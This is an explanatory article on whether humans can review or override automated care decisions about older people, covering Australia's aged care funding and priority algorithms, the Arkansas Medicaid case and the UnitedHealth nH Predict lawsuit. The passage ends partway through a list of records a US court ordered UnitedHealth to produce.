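# Human review and override in automated decisions about older people

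## What does keeping a person in the decision mean?

Governments and insurers use software to help decide how much care an older person receives, how soon it starts and when payment for it stops. An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, using fixed rules or a model learned from data. Most of these systems involve people at some stage, such as a nurse who asks the questions, an official who signs the letter or a reviewer who hears the appeal. Critics often ask for "a human in the loop", and the agencies running the systems often reply that they already have one. Both may be right, because the phrase does not specify what that person can change.

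### One assessment in four steps

An Australian family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates federal administration, about their mother's home care. She had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs, and the government's system gave her a wait of ten to eleven months. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), a French account of the Ombudsman's report, describes the complaint. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but an assessment like hers is easy to follow because the government publishes its instructions to staff in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026).

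The assessment begins with an assessor, who meets or speaks to the older adult and records their needs in a long digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The questions cover walking, washing, cooking, money, memory, continence and the help that family members already give. Completing it takes skill, because the department wants assessors to watch people do things where possible instead of relying on their descriptions, and because some questions that look factual require judgement. For example, the assessor must answer yes or no to whether the person needs urgent services. This may involve distinguishing a carer in crisis, who can no longer go on, from one who is exhausted but still coping.

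Software then does the scoring. One algorithm classifies the person as ineligible, eligible for the entry-level Commonwealth Home Support Program, or eligible for one of eight funding classes in the larger Support at Home program. Those classes range from about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A separate algorithm uses seven criteria to set the person's place in the queue for Support at Home money.

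| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Identifies as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Has an assessed cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Needs urgent ongoing services | 2 |
| Lives in a rural or remote area and waited over six months from referral to completed assessment | 1 |
| Has motor neurone disease | 5 |

Five points or more put a person in the Urgent category, four in High, two or three in Medium, and one or none in Standard. A woman who lives in secure housing in a city and is neither Aboriginal nor Torres Strait Islander can reach Urgent only if she has motor neurone disease. If she lives alone, has dementia and needs services urgently, she gets four points, which puts her in High. If the mother in the complaint had motor neurone disease, today's table would put her in Urgent on that ground alone. If she had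 Parkinson's disease or multiple sclerosis, the diagnosis itself would add no points.

An assessment delegate, a person the government has authorised to approve care, then makes the legal decision. The delegate checks consent, evidence and the support plan, and compares the algorithm's funding level on the screen with the level the assessor recommends. If the assessor has picked a higher level of ongoing home support because the calculated one looked too low, the delegate must change it back to the calculated level. The delegate can return the questionnaire to the assessor once to correct errors in the answers. For the queue, the delegate checks the seven inputs but sees the resulting category only after saving the approval.

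Review is the last step, and it happens only if someone asks for it. The family has 28 days from the decision notice to write to the department. An official who had no part in the original decision then has 90 days to reconsider it. The official may seek new evidence from doctors or care providers and may conclude that an answer in the questionnaire was wrong. If the corrected answers produce a different level, the mother gets it. But the official works under the same legal limits as the delegate, so if every answer is accurate, the official cannot raise the level just because it looks far too low.

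By this point three people have handled the case. All of them had some influence over the inputs to the calculation, but none could replace the result.

### Five arrangements

It helps to describe a system by what the person in it can change and at which step. Five arrangements account for most cases, and a single system can contain all of them, as the Australian one does.

An automated decision may involve no human in the individual case. For example, when an older person's record changes to show that she now lives alone or has no fixed address, the software recalculates her priority category automatically. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, is a notorious example. People designed the scheme, but Laura Davy, a public policy lecturer at the Australian National University, points out in her commentary *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that its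 debt notices went out with no human involvement in individual cases.

Under another arrangement, a human only enters data. That is the assessor's position whenever the recommendation is for ongoing home support. According to talking points from October 2025 in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, the assessor must accept the result. The government's answer to its critics, as Pearls and Irritations' *If Support at Home is the answer, what is the problem?* (2026) relates it, is that humans are involved at every step. This is true in a limited sense, and data entry matters a good deal when the answers fix the outcome. The arrangement also gives assessors a reason to slant the answers when they expect a wrong result and have no other way to prevent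 it.

A human may instead have to approve the output before it takes effect. How much protection this gives depends on whether the approver can refuse. The Australian delegate must approve a funding level but cannot reject one that follows correctly from the answers. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that deliver US Medicare benefits, mostly to people aged 65 and over. A clinician who must approve a plan's denial of care can refuse. The concern there is more about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

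Another arrangement lets a person override the system's output by replacing it with a different decision. The output stands unless this person steps in. Australian assessors have this power for certain kinds of care. To recommend short-term restorative care, end-of-life care at home, or a nursing home place without home services alongside it, an assessor will often have to override the calculated home support level, select a reason and explain it in writing. After the same visit, that assessor has no authority to change the level of ongoing home support. The software still allows the change, but the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing warns assessors that making it is unlawful.

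Override also differs from the older practice of leaving the decision to a professional. According to Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*, until November 2025 a clinical assessor gathered the information and then used judgement to approve one of four funding levels. The assessor started from the person and had no calculated level to override.

Finally, a person may review the decision only on appeal. Anyone who does not appeal keeps the machine's output, right or wrong. The reviewer may be able to make a completely new decision or, like the Australian official, may only be able to correct the inputs and run the calculation again.

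### Points tables and learned models

Officials sometimes answer concerns about these systems by saying that they are not artificial intelligence. Australia's aged care minister, Sam Rae, told parliament that "There is no artificial intelligence in our aged care assessment system", according to Andrew Brown's report for the Australian Associated Press, *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. Rae has a fair case if "artificial intelligence" is given its usual meaning.

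A rule-based algorithm is a written set of scores and thresholds that turns answers into a result without learning from data. The queue table above is purely rule-based. Anyone can check its result by hand, and the same answers always give the same category. Developers fit a predictive model to past cases so that it can estimate something about a new one, such as how many days of nursing care a patient will need after a broken hip. A statistical procedure works out how much weight to give each fact by finding the weights that best match what happened to earlier patients, rather than using weights someone wrote down in advance.

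Someone reviewing a result from a points table can see which answer moved the person from one category to another, and can ask who chose the points and why. If the result comes from a predictive model, the reviewer may have little more than the estimate. That estimate may be accurate on average for similar patients but badly wrong for one of them, even if every entry is correct and nobody chose to treat her that way.

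Real systems do not always fall on one side. The Australian funding algorithm has three layers: what the person can do, how far existing help already meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that complicate their situation. In an October 2025 email among the papers from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, an official explains that the legal rules set out the first two layers but do not specify the regression equations that make up the compounding factors. A regression equation is a formula whose weights normally come from fitting it to data. The department built the algorithm on more than 22,000 assessments from 2023 and refined it with over 200,000 later ones. The Hindustan Times article adds that the developers relied on experts' estimates of how much support a given set of answers called for. It also says there is no public evidence of the stronger test of following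 people up to see whether the services they received led to good outcomes.

The term "rules-based algorithm" in the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* is reasonable for something that applies a fixed formula, but less apt if it suggests that data had no part in setting that formula. The same official wrote that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. That may be so, but they would need the equations. The department published information about the algorithm in October 2026, but EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman was not yet sure whether outsiders could use it to reproduce results.

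Whether a tool counts as AI matters very little for the older person. Davy calls the question beside the point and asks instead whether people can see how the tool works, whether professionals can exercise judgement and whether anyone answers for the outcome. This seems right, because a points table and a learned model both reduce a person to a limited list of inputs, and both can go wrong when the thing that matters most about her is not on the list. Correcting the answers does not help in that case. The technique affects how hard it is to find out why a result is wrong, but law, contract or management determines whether anybody may change it.

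Both techniques turn up across the main decisions about older people:

- Home care funding often depends on a scored questionnaire, in Australia and in US states such as Arkansas.
- Queue priority can come from a points table like the one above.
- For length of rehabilitation, some US insurers have used predictive models to estimate how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility after leaving hospital.
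- Treatment approval, or prior authorization, is the permission an insurer requires before it will pay, and insurers use software to sort the requests.
- Pension eligibility mostly turns on age, residence, income and assets, which a computer can test against fixed thresholds.

### What makes some older people vulnerable

In these decisions, a person is vulnerable if a wrong result would harm them more than it would harm most people, or if they would find it harder to get the result corrected. Several circumstances make people vulnerable, at different steps in the process.

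Cognitive impairment can distort the process from the start. A man with dementia may tell the assessor that he cooks every evening when he has not done so for a year. Unless somebody notices, the software will process his answer correctly but assign him the wrong level of support. Australian law presumes that every older person can make their own decisions, and the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing tells assessors to support people in doing so. It also warns that this ability may vary from day to day, which is a problem for any system that relies heavily on one interview.

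An error does more harm when the person depends on the service. A borrower can try another bank if one turns them down, but someone who cannot wash or take medicine without help has no alternative unless they can pay privately or a relative steps in, and the relative may be close to giving up. The department's signs of urgent risk include malnutrition, missed medication and repeated falls, all of which can get worse during a dispute over funding.

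Some people also have little time to wait. In October 2025, according to the Australian National Audit Office, about 113,150 people were waiting for an aged care assessment, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. Scoring happens only after that wait, and a review can take a further 90 days, which is roughly the life expectancy at which a person qualifies for Australia's end-of-life home care. SBS News reported on John Wilson, a 91-year-old who died before his government funding arrived. His daughter, Lynne Meehan, who had worked in intensive care for 28 years, said she had never seen anything so complicated.

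If a family like that struggles, others will fail to get through the forms and online systems. An Australian who wants a review must ask in writing and give reasons, often without knowing how the answers led to the score. Poor eyesight, limited English or no internet connection makes this harder. So does isolation, because relatives and friends often spot the mistakes and make the phone calls. The department lets an assessor receive notice of letters sent to a vulnerable person who has nobody to help, but the assessor has to think to turn this on.

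These difficulties come from a person's circumstances rather than from age itself. Dementia becomes more common late in life, but many older people have none of these difficulties. A clear-headed woman of 90 with savings and a persistent son may be far better placed than a man of 66 who lives alone after a stroke. Circumstances can also change suddenly, such as when a spouse dies or a hospital discharges a patient early. The department tells assessors that the same risk can mean different degrees of vulnerability in different people, but its queue table gives one point for any assessed cognitive impairment, however severe.

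## What happens when assessors cannot change the result?

Australia's Support at Home program began on 1 November 2025, the day a new Aged Care Act took effect. Since then, the Integrated Assessment Tool has set each person's level of ongoing home care funding and their priority for receiving it, and neither the assessor nor the delegate has had the power to change either result. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), assessors had to restart assessments that were in progress on 1 November, including some they had completed that only needed a delegate's decision.

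### From answers to a funding level

The Australian Government (2025) set out the funding formula in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025, made shortly before the program began. The formula combines two scores with a yes-or-no test. The functional independence score runs from 0 to 48 and rises with how much the person can do unaided. The needs met score runs from 0 to 36 and is higher when family, friends or services already meet more of the person's needs. The test is whether the person has significant "compounding factors", based on the answers about cognition, medical conditions and medicines, social life, bladder and bowel control, the carer's situation, mental health and frailty.

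| Functional independence score | Needs met score | Result without significant compounding factors | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42–48 | Any | Entry-level program | Entry-level program |
| 35–41 | 31–36 | Entry-level program | Entry-level program |
| 35–41 | 0–30 | Entry-level program | Level 1 |
| 30–34 | 30–36 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| 30–34 | 0–29 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| 25–29 | 28–36 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
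| 25–29 | 0–27 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| 0–24 | 29–36 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| 0–24 | 23–28 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
| 0–24 | 0–22 | Level 7 | Level 8 |

The result depends mainly on everyday function. The function score puts the person in a band, and the compounding factors together can raise the result by at most one level. For the most independent people, these factors cannot raise it at all.

This matters a great deal for people with dementia. Suppose a man with moderate dementia is physically fit, and the assessor records that he can dress, shower, cook and walk to the shops. If his function score is 43, he goes into the entry-level program whatever his cognition score is. According to the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, the algorithm may treat such a person as independent because he can physically perform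 a task, even though he lacks the judgement to do it safely without supervision. A careful assessor might record that he needs supervision in the shower or at the stove, which could lower his function score. Some of these results may therefore come from how assessors answer the function questions, but the design leaves very little room for the cognition score to compensate later.

A one-point difference in score can also change the result by three levels. A woman with a needs met score of 20 and no significant compounding factors gets level 4 if her function score is 25, but level 7 if it is 24. Severe dementia, incontinence and a carer close to collapse can together add only one level as compounding factors. A jump this large makes a small scoring mistake very expensive, although any formula with bands has cutoffs, and experienced nurses choosing among eight levels would also disagree sometimes.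 According to the Hindustan Times article, being even one level out costs between about A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The article also points out that the tool contains 11 separate validated tests, each with its own error rate, and that these errors compound when the tool combines them.

The Inspector-General makes the more basic objection that the process is not a true needs assessment, which would establish what support the person requires, which services would provide it and what those services cost. The algorithm goes straight from the answers to a funding class, and the person then has to fit their care to the money. Nobody has to check, in an individual case, whether the money will buy the care that the assessor thinks necessary. The use of funding classes doesn't by itself show that the amounts are wrong, because they are a common way to share out a budget.

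### What assessors and delegates can still change

Assessors have considerable influence over the answers. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide* (2025) divides the main assessment into parts such as function, cognition, behaviour and the carer, and assessors decide which of the validated tests to use as they go. They also write the support plan, but according to Socialmag's account of the Ombudsman's report, they can prepare it and approve certain services only within the limits set by the computed result.

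Delegates who have approved a decision can still request a correction within 42 days of the original decision if somebody identifies an error, according to internal papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026). If an assessor mistakenly recorded that a woman can get out of bed alone, a correction may change her level. But a correction, like a formal review, can only deal with wrong answers.

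The papers include answers that officials prepared for questions from assessment organisations in October 2025. One question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. Officials wrote that assessors could not, but should consider culturally appropriate tests where these fit. Another question was whether the calculation would allow for hardship or other extenuating circumstances. Officials described the algorithm's three layers, which they said ensure that people with similar characteristics and functional needs receive the same funding. They offered no separate route for someone whose circumstances fall outside those layers.

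As the software still let assessors enter a different level, the department planned to monitor overrides from 1 November. It would contact organisations whose overrides did not fit the guidance, at first taking what it called a supportive and educational approach. With little extra work, the department could also use these records to look for faults in the formula. If assessors in many places try to raise the level for the same kind of person, that is an early sign of a fault and shows where to investigate, though it is not proof, since assessors can share a mistaken view.

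### How the override disappeared

The department collected 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial of the tool from April 2023. It then hired Taylor Fry, a consulting firm, to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. Taylor Fry understood that it was still undecided how far a human decision-maker would keep final responsibility for eligibility and funding, and that further testing would inform that decision.

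In its review, which is among the released papers, the firm considered the data mainly as a basis for a system that would run alongside funding assessments in 2024–25 without directly determining funding. It called such a period prudent for any classification system meant for funding. It listed the possibility that a person would still make the final decision as both an important consideration in its opinion and a limitation on it. The firm's scope did not include whether the system would perform well enough to do without that person.

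Taylor Fry also found that the trial had produced little data on some subjects. Assessors hardly used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these were. Fewer than 3% of participants completed the scales for incontinence or depression, probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Cognition, incontinence and depression all feed into the compounding factors. Assessments done after the review, which the department used to refine the algorithm, may have filled these gaps.

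The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that, according to officials at a Senate inquiry, the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024. Assessors seem to have heard much later. HelloCare (2026), a trade publication, says they had been told they could exercise clinical judgement over the algorithm's outputs, but lost this ability in November 2025 without consultation or announcement. One critic it cites, Lynda Henderson, a consultant who had worked on the tool's design, called the finished system a betrayal of what her group had meant to build.

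The released papers show that on 31 October 2025, the day before the program began, the department issued a new version of the assessment manual that limited overrides to short-term care and residential care. Officials also had a script for phoning assessment organisations. The script described the change as a clarification based on clear legal guidance, on the grounds that section 81-10 did not allow anyone to recommend or approve an ongoing level different from the calculated one. One of the prepared questions was plainer: "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The department's reading of the rules looks correct. But the government wrote those rules, so they explain why the department had to tell assessors to stop, not why assessors had lost the power to override.

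Rintoul's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports that health officials acknowledged at a parliamentary hearing in June 2026 that they had not consulted anyone on the final algorithm or audited it. Critics also say the government never trialled the algorithm, which Aged Care Guide attributes to evidence at Senate Estimates. There was a trial in 2023 that tested the questions and supplied data for building a formula, but it did not test the finished formula under the new law, with nobody able to change its result.

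### Working the priority rule

Funding level and priority are separate results, so a person with a high funding level can still wait a long time. Section 87-5 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets priority by adding up points. A woman with dementia might urgently need home support and live with a husband who is frail himself.

- She gets 1 point for cognitive impairment and 2 for urgent need. Her total is 3, which is Medium.
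- If she lived alone, she would get 1 more point. Her total would be 4, which is High.
- Urgent requires 5 points. More severe dementia would not supply the missing point, and neither would a more desperate situation at home.

The extra point for living alone makes sense as a rough sign that nobody is there to help. The woman in this case doesn't get it because she lives with her husband, though he may need help as much as she does. If he died, she would get the point and move up a category. His frailty might affect her funding level, since the carer's situation is one of the compounding factors, but the points table doesn't include it. An assessor who sees both of them struggling can record an urgent need, but the woman already has the 2 points for that.

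The difference matters because the waits are long. The Inspector-General reports that Urgent means access within a month, while the estimated wait is six to seven months for Medium and seven to eight for Standard. These waits start only after the assessment. The median time from first application to the start of ongoing Support at Home services was 347 days, according to a departmental report of April 2026.

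On 31 December 2025, 129 of the 131,366 people on the priority list were in Urgent, the top category, or about one in a thousand. This understates the category's size, because people who get a place within a month spend little time on the list. The share of places released is a better guide. In the first three months of 2026, 1% of places went to people in Urgent and 4.4% to people in High.

A category for emergencies ought to be small, so low numbers alone don't show that the rule is wrong. The Inspector-General argues that many people with a legitimately urgent need fall well short of five points, and that tight criteria let the government take longer to release places. The scoring supports her first point, because an assessor's finding that someone needs services urgently is worth only two points, which alone puts the person in Medium.

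### Repairing the rule for one disease

Motor neurone disease destroys the nerves that control movement, and it usually progresses quickly. Until June 2026, a man with the disease who lived with his wife in a city and had no cognitive impairment could get at most 2 points, for urgent need, unless he was homeless or Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander. That put him in Medium, and nobody handling his case could move him up, even if they knew he might lose the use of his hands while he waited.

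The minister, Sam Rae, changed the rule for everyone with motor neurone disease. The Australian Government's *Aged Care Amendment (Motor Neurone Disease Priority) Rules 2026* (2026) added a seventh row to the points table, worth 5 points, which is enough on its own for Urgent. Rae signed the amendment on 4 June and it came into force on 6 June. It applies back to 1 November 2025, so people already in the queue benefit too. In a statement published by the NDIS (2026), Australia's disability insurance scheme, the government said it made the change because the disease is rare, incurable and fatal and invariably brings rapid physical decline. The change also matched the NDIS's existing priority pathway for younger people with the disease.

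This was a good but limited fix. It is public, it treats everyone with the diagnosis alike, and nobody has to persuade an official to make an exception. But it came seven months after the program began, and back-dating a place in the queue cannot give a dying person those months of care. It also covers only people who had the disease at their most recent assessment, so anyone who develops it later needs to be assessed again. The amendment changes only priority, so it doesn't help that man if the funding formula gives him too low a level.

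With an override, a delegate could have moved the first such patient up in November 2025, before anyone in Canberra had noticed the problem, but the next patient would have depended on a different delegate agreeing. Amending the rule suits a group that shares a diagnosis and has advocates. It does much less for a person whose urgency comes from an unusual combination of common problems, because there may be no category to add to the table. Aged Care Insite's *Gov't fast-tracks aged care services for people with Motor Neurone Disease* (2026) reports that the government also ordered a rapid review of the priority mechanism, so it seems to have recognised that the problem went beyond one disease.

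### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, announced an investigation in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on 26 October, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. His main conclusion was that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Under current law, assessors had no authority to replace a result, even one they judged clinically inappropriate.

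Some of his sharpest criticism was of the department's grasp of its own rules. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that officials had not understood "key components of the legal framework" they were responsible for, and perhaps still did not. This is hard to reconcile with the assurance about clear legal guidance that officials had given assessment organisations a year earlier.

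Anderson also found that outsiders could not see how the tool turned answers into results. Without more transparency, he wrote, it was a "technological black box". EconoTimes reports that the department had failed to comply with two recommendations of the royal commission into Robodebt, the automated debt scheme. One was to provide a route to review, plain-language explanations, and public access to the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

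Other findings dealt with supervision. According to UA.News, the department did not make sure that the organisations it pays to carry out assessments met the quality controls in their contracts, or verify that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications. Socialmag adds that the department made too little use of complaints to detect faults. These findings bear on the department's main defence, that aged care money is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently and fairly. A fixed formula gives the same result for the same answers, but if two assessors with different training would answer differently about the same person, the results can differ too, and under the current rules no one can use judgement to correct them.

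The department also pointed to its evidence, the 22,000 trial assessments of 2023 and the 200,000 or more from 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News, he thought the government's public information had given the impression that they concerned the current version. There is no reason to doubt the figures, and they mean the department had plenty of data on how older people answer the questions. To find out whether the present formula gives a particular person enough care, the department would need to compare the formula's results with other evidence, such as the judgement of clinicians who have not seen the calculated level, or what happened to people afterwards.

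The Ombudsman did not make that comparison either. His investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. This evidence is not enough to support Orange City Life's summary that many of the outcomes were inappropriate. He did establish that the department could not show the system was fair, and that people inside it had no lawful way to fix a result they believed was wrong. Both are serious faults in a public system, even if its error rate turns out to be low.

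One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision in some cases. The department noted this recommendation and pointed to its own, narrower escalation process. Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that in November a Senate committee also called for an override. The government has announced an independent review of both the funding and the priority mechanisms, due to be published in the first half of 2027. In a joint statement, Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, conceded some of the criticism: "We have heard that the assessment system isn't always getting it right."

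### How common are wrong results?

Nobody has published an error rate for the tool, so the evidence consists of complaints, review requests and individual accounts. These are consistent with each other, but they are weaker evidence than people might assume from the public argument about it.

The Inspector-General writes that "media coverage and anecdotal accounts" suggest the tool is delivering inappropriate outcomes. She has heard many accounts of people whose funding does not meet their needs, and some reports were about people who felt they had no option but to enter residential care. These accounts are good evidence that the problem exists and show how it can affect a person, but they can't show how common it is, because people take their bad experiences to an Inspector-General and not their satisfactory ones. The Hindustan Times article reports a 50% rise in requests to the Older Persons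 Advocacy Network in three months, a figure with the same weakness. The article also says the algorithm may systematically allocate less than experts would, but it cites no study that measured this.

David Batt's *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, an opposition politician's page citing Senate Estimates, reports 989 formal requests for review in the first five months of the new system, compared with 170 in the whole of the 2024–25 financial year. That is about 198 a month, up from 14. Press coverage and the new program's new categories may account for part of the rise, but a fourteenfold increase is hard to explain without considerable dissatisfaction.

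Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 requests for review. Reviewers decided 224 of them, affirming 92 decisions and varying or setting aside 132 (59% of those decided). Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the other 102 had no legal standing. The 59% doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, because people with the most surprising results are the most likely to ask for a review, and people who get more than they need have no reason to ask. The figures don't include the reasons for the changes, but reviewers must apply the same formula, so many changes probably came from correcting an answer or adding information that the assessor had missed.

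That would partly support the department, which has attributed wrong results to what assessors enter. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the independent MP Monique Ryan replied that this "missed the point". Ryan and the department may be talking about different errors. Bad inputs are surely common in a system with unverified qualifications and many telephone assessments. The Inspector-General has repeatedly heard from assessors that older people understate their need for help, which is hard to notice without seeing them move around their home. Better training, more home visits and a correction process would reduce such mistakes, but they would not help the physically fit man with dementia whose answers are accurate, because the mistake in his case, if it is one, is in the table.

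### Arkansas

Arkansas took a similar step almost ten years earlier. Its Medicaid program, public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers to visit people aged 65 and over and younger adults with physical disabilities who would otherwise qualify for a nursing home. Until the end of 2015, a state nurse visited each person, asked a long list of questions from a questionnaire called ArPath, and used professional judgement to set the weekly hours of care. From January 2016, the nurse still asked the questions, but an algorithm used the answers to place the person in one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups", which determined the hours. The state defended the change much as Australia later would, saying it would stop different nurses from giving similar people different amounts of help.

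Colin Lecher's 2018 report for The Verge, *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, described Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved. Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued the state's Department of Human Services. The Arkansas Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* records that their hours had fallen by 43% on average, and that people had gone without food, stayed in soiled clothes, missed treatments and faced a greater risk of falling. The plaintiffs had profound physical disabilities and many were well under 65, so their experience is indirect evidence about older people, but the same algorithm set the hours for both groups.

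The litigation also exposed errors in the software. Lecher reports that the vendor had mistakenly used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. The program had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong calculations for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The assessment questions could also produce answers that were literally true but misleading, as when an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems.

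A nurse who could override the program could have restored a patient's hours as soon as she saw that they were too low. But she could not have found the coding error that way, because she would have seen only one patient's strange result. Finding the error required comparing many such results or checking the program against its specification, and in Arkansas that happened only after people sued. In Australia, the same kind of check depends on whether outside experts can reproduce the tool's results from the information the department published in October 2026.

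The plaintiffs won on procedure. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their hours, largely because the state had probably failed to give the public proper notice that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. In May 2018 a trial judge barred the state from using the method until it had adopted the rule correctly, and then blocked an emergency rule that would have kept the method in use. The state moved to a different way of calculating hours in 2019. The courts never had to decide whether a state that gives the public proper notice may let a formula set a person's care with no one able to change the result.

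## What happens when a clinician must approve every denial?

The nurses in Arkansas and the assessors in Australia could see that a result was wrong but had no power to change it. Two American programs work under a rule that seems to solve this problem by letting software sort cases and estimate needs but allowing only a qualified clinician to refuse care. How well the rule protects patients depends on what happens to the clinician and their employer when the clinician disagrees with the software.

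### Where nH Predict enters the process

After a stroke or a broken hip, an older American often moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. A Medicare Advantage plan has to pay for the stay while the patient meets Medicare's criteria, mainly that she needs skilled care every day and, as a practical matter, can get it only in such a facility. naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020, manages these stays for UnitedHealth's plans and some other insurers. Its model, nH Predict, estimates how long a stay will last.

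In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the families suing UnitedHealth say the model compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, gave an overlapping list of inputs in a statement quoted in Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*: cognition, mobility and the ability to perform daily activities.

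The fullest public account of how staff use nH Predict is UnitedHealth Group's own *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The model estimates the patient's length of stay, how much function she will regain, how intensive her therapy will be, how much help she will need at home, how likely she is to return to hospital and where similar patients went next. A care coordinator, usually a nurse or a physical therapist, can use these estimates to order equipment or arrange home care before the patient leaves.

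The coordinator also uses the prediction to help set the date of the next coverage review, although the company says the coordinator's own clinical judgement determines the schedule. On that date the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Coordinators may not deny care. About 1,500 coordinators follow patients already in a facility, and naviHealth has about 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth Group says that only these physicians refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually without relying on nH Predict.

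On this account, the model produces an estimate, not a decision, so nobody needs to override it. But the estimate helps determine when a patient has to justify staying. A woman with a predicted stay of 17 days may face a review around day 17, while a woman with a longer prediction may have another week before her review.

### The alleged 1% target

The plaintiffs say the estimate works as a limit. They allege that UnitedHealth set targets to keep stays within 1% of the days the model projected, and that it disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated. They cite a November 2023 article by Casey Ross and Bob Herman in STAT, a health news outlet. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, naviHealth's internal documents contained the target for 2023.

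UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the whole paragraph containing both claims, without elaborating, so it is unclear whether the company means that it had no target, had a looser one, or had one but never disciplined anyone over it. No court has ruled on either claim.

If there was such a target, it could only have been an average, because 1% of a 20-day stay is about five hours. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients whom the model expects to stay 20 days each. The target would allow four days beyond the predicted total of 400. If one patient needs ten more days than predicted, others have to leave earlier than predicted or the coordinator misses the target.

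A manager could defend tracking the figure across a very large group, where a good model should get the average about right, but a single coordinator has too few patients for chance errors to even out. If individual stays typically miss the prediction by ten days in either direction, a coordinator would need about 2,500 patients for the chance error in the average to shrink to 1% of the average stay. A coordinator with a normal caseload who regularly hit the target would almost have to be adjusting the length of stays to match the predictions.

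She could do that without denying anyone, by referring more patients to a medical director and referring them sooner. The medical director would still have to find that the patient no longer met Medicare's criteria, so the target alone could not end anybody's coverage. But reviewers get some cases wrong, so more referrals mean more opportunities to refuse care wrongly. A physician would still have made every refusal, as UnitedHealth says. The two sides' accounts are therefore less contradictory than they sound, because physicians could be making all the denials while the model strongly influenced how many there were.

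Gene Lokken, whose estate is the lead plaintiff, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He began physical therapy in early July, once the bones had healed enough. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing facility from 1 to 20 July and then stopped, saying more days were not medically necessary. His family appealed unsuccessfully and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later. UnitedHealth admits the dates of coverage and the appeals but denies the family's claim that it ignored his therapist's notes.

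His family gives no nH Predict estimate, so his story can't show that the model cut off his care. The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth's staff refuse requests for these reports because the information is proprietary. Another plaintiff, Glennette Kell, says that after each denial she asked which doctor had decided she no longer needed care, and the company would not tell her. If that is right, the physician's involvement gave her very little, because she could not ask what the doctor had read or have her own surgeon call to argue.

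The claim that the model has a "90% error rate" is much weaker. The plaintiffs derive it from the share of denials overturned on appeal. That share has the same weakness as the Australian review figures, and it doesn't measure the model's predictions.

### What the courts have decided

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* because federal Medicare law displaces them, but he let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The remaining question is whether the company kept that promise, so the case will deal much more with who made the decisions than with whether patients like Lokken needed more care.

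UnitedHealth then resisted handing over many of its records. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on this on 9 March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). She ordered the company to produce:

- its policies for deciding post-acute claims, meaning claims for care after a hospital stay, back to January 2017;
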